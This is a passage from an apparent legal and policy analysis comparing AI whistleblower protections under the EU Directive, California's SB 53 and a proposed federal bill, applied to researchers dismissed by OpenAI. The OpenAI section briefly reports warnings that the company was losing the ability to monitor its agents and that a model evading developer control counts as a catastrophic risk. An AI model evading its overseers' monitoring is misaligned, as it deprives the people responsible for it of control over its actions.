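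Democrats will then control both chambers, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the bill's six original sponsors were Democrats, so the change of control will not necessarily hurt its chances. For now, no federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers.

### What other federal proposals would do to state law

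In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order cannot repeal SB 53, but Congress could override the California law.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House published in June 2026, would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have moved the rules in the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The draft included its own whistleblower protections.

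Its authors later split it up, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws that are more protective. She has not released the full text.

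The July version could still have weakened SB 53's protection, even though whistleblowing is not among those three subjects. If Congress overrode California's transparency rules, a covered employee could no longer claim protection for reporting a breach of them and might have to show a danger from a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would still help employees in California because it also covers breaches of federal law. Staff in states without a similar statute would depend on whatever protection Congress added.

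The industry argues for a single national standard on the grounds that different state rules are costly to follow. Employees could benefit from one too, since an engineer who moved from San Francisco to Austin would keep the same rights.

### Employers' objections

SB 53 deals with most of the concern about trade secrets that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly raised while lobbying. It protects only reports made to officials and certain people inside the company, and it exempts those reports from public records requests. The attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to another part of government.

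The objection has more force against the federal bill. A whistleblower could give technical details to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill sets no rules for how members must handle those details. The Constitution also prevents a company from suing a member over what they say in a debate. Congress could reduce the risk by directing sensitive technical material to an agency or committee that can store it securely, while letting whistleblowers describe the danger itself to any member.

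Trade secret law is also a problem for whistleblowers. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking, so it might not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill provides an express defence to a trade secrets suit. A court might treat such a suit as retaliation, but an employee could not be sure of that before making a report.

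Another objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is vague. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have applied the same wording to federal employees for decades without making them wait for a catastrophe. That record should somewhat reassure employers, but it offers less guidance on AI systems with new abilities.

The bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" has no such history. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove the phrase. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. This overstates the burden, because the bill also protects anyone who reasonably believes that the company has failed to respond properly. They also warn, more convincingly, that a company could point to a cosmetic measure as its response. The phrase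 protects a company that has found a danger and dealt with it well, but an employee who reported the danger to a regulator on the day it was discovered might not be covered.

Congress has protected whistleblowers in other industries despite risks similar to the one executives fear, that their companies will become unmanageable. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for several industries, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines. Employers in those industries can still dismiss people for reasons they can prove.

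AI safety teams are a harder case. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as California's general labour law does. The presumption would never lapse for a researcher who makes such a report every month. A company could still rebut the presumption, but would need careful records of poor work or misconduct before every dismissal.

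### What reformers want to add

Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill but think it fails to cover several groups of people and several forms of retaliation. They work with AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, both of which favour stronger protection.

The clearest example from Gitau and colleagues is the outside tester. Some evaluation organisations test models before release under an unpaid partnership with the developer, and a tester might discover that the developer had published only the favourable results. The bill protects people only against retaliation by an employer that pays them, so the tester would have no claim against the developer if it cut off their access or pressed their organisation to dismiss them. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

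Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention equity. It provides for double back pay without defining pay, and courts disagree about whether unvested shares count as pay. Gitau and colleagues think the present wording would probably allow a claim for equity, but that the uncertainty could deter senior staff from reporting.

The difference could be large. Self-reported figures put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose such an engineer is out of work for two years after a dismissal. If back pay means salary alone, she gets:

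2 × 2 × $278,500 = $1,114,000

That equals the salary and equity she would have received over the two years, so the doubling only makes up for the equity left out of back pay. If back pay includes equity, she gets $2,228,000. Neither figure includes interest or any rise in the share price.

Other proposals would let whistleblowers on visas stay and work in the United States while their complaints are pending, and would cover reports of breaches of state AI laws. As it stands, the bill would protect a report that a company had broken SB 53 only if the conduct also breached federal law, left a serious danger unaddressed or involved a security lapse. Gitau and colleagues also propose fining companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for retaliation, banning contracts that discourage reports, and protecting some disclosures to the press under conditions like those in the Directive.

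### The OpenAI dismissals under SB 53

OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under SB 53. The three researchers it dismissed in 2026 would probably meet the law's narrow definition of a covered employee, since Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitoring models' reasoning and Jasmine Wang worked on safety cases.

SB 53 would not protect the researchers' conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, METR's contractor, even if those conversations concerned a catastrophic risk, because neither he nor METR is on the list of recipients. The researchers would have to show that OpenAI dismissed them at least partly because of what they had told people inside the company.

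Korbak has the best chance. He says he warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. A warning to his manager would count even if he didn't use a formal channel, and a model evading its developer's control is one of the listed catastrophic risks. The Hugging Face break-in would help him show that the risk was foreseeable. But he would also need reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could hurt more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and that the danger was specific. A general warning that monitoring was getting worse might not be enough.

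He would have an easier case if he had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking a promise in its published safety framework or misleading the public about its safeguards. That would be a report of a breach of SB 53, and he would not need to estimate casualties. He has not publicly described making such a report.

Balesni and Wang would face the same difficulty as under the Directive, because neither has publicly described reporting a present danger or breach. Balesni would also have to show that he told someone on SB 53's list. The senior executive he spoke to may have had authority over him, but it is debatable whether a single board member does.

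If Korbak proved that a protected warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI could not rely on an unexplained "breach of trust", just as it could not under the Directive. He could also ask for an injunction before trial, and the judge would have to consider the fear he says his former colleagues now feel.

The two other OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring during tests may have had stronger protection than any of the three. If they spoke after SB 53 took effect and OpenAI's framework promised adequate monitoring, they were reporting a breach of state law to people who could correct it.

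### Europe, California and the federal bill compared

Of the three measures, only the Directive protects some disclosures to the press, and only the Directive provides an express defence against trade-secret and defamation suits. The American measures are better at covering dangers that don't involve breaking a rule. The table describes the federal bill as introduced in 2025.

| | EU Directive with Article 87 | California's SB 53 | Federal bill (not in force) |
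|---|---|---|---|
| Covered people | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and applicants | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Covered matters | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses |
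| Recipients | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |
| Press disclosure | Protected on strict conditions | Not protected | Not protected |
| Burden of proof | Employee shows a report and later harm; employer must justify its action | Employee shows the report contributed; employer needs clear and convincing evidence | Employee shows the report contributed; employer needs clear and convincing evidence |
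| Protection from suits | Defence to claims over secrecy, trade secrets and defamation | Ban on contracts that prevent protected reports; no express defence to other claims | No waiver of rights by contract; no express defence to other claims |
| Remedies | Full compensation and interim relief under national law | Early injunctions, legal fees, and remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
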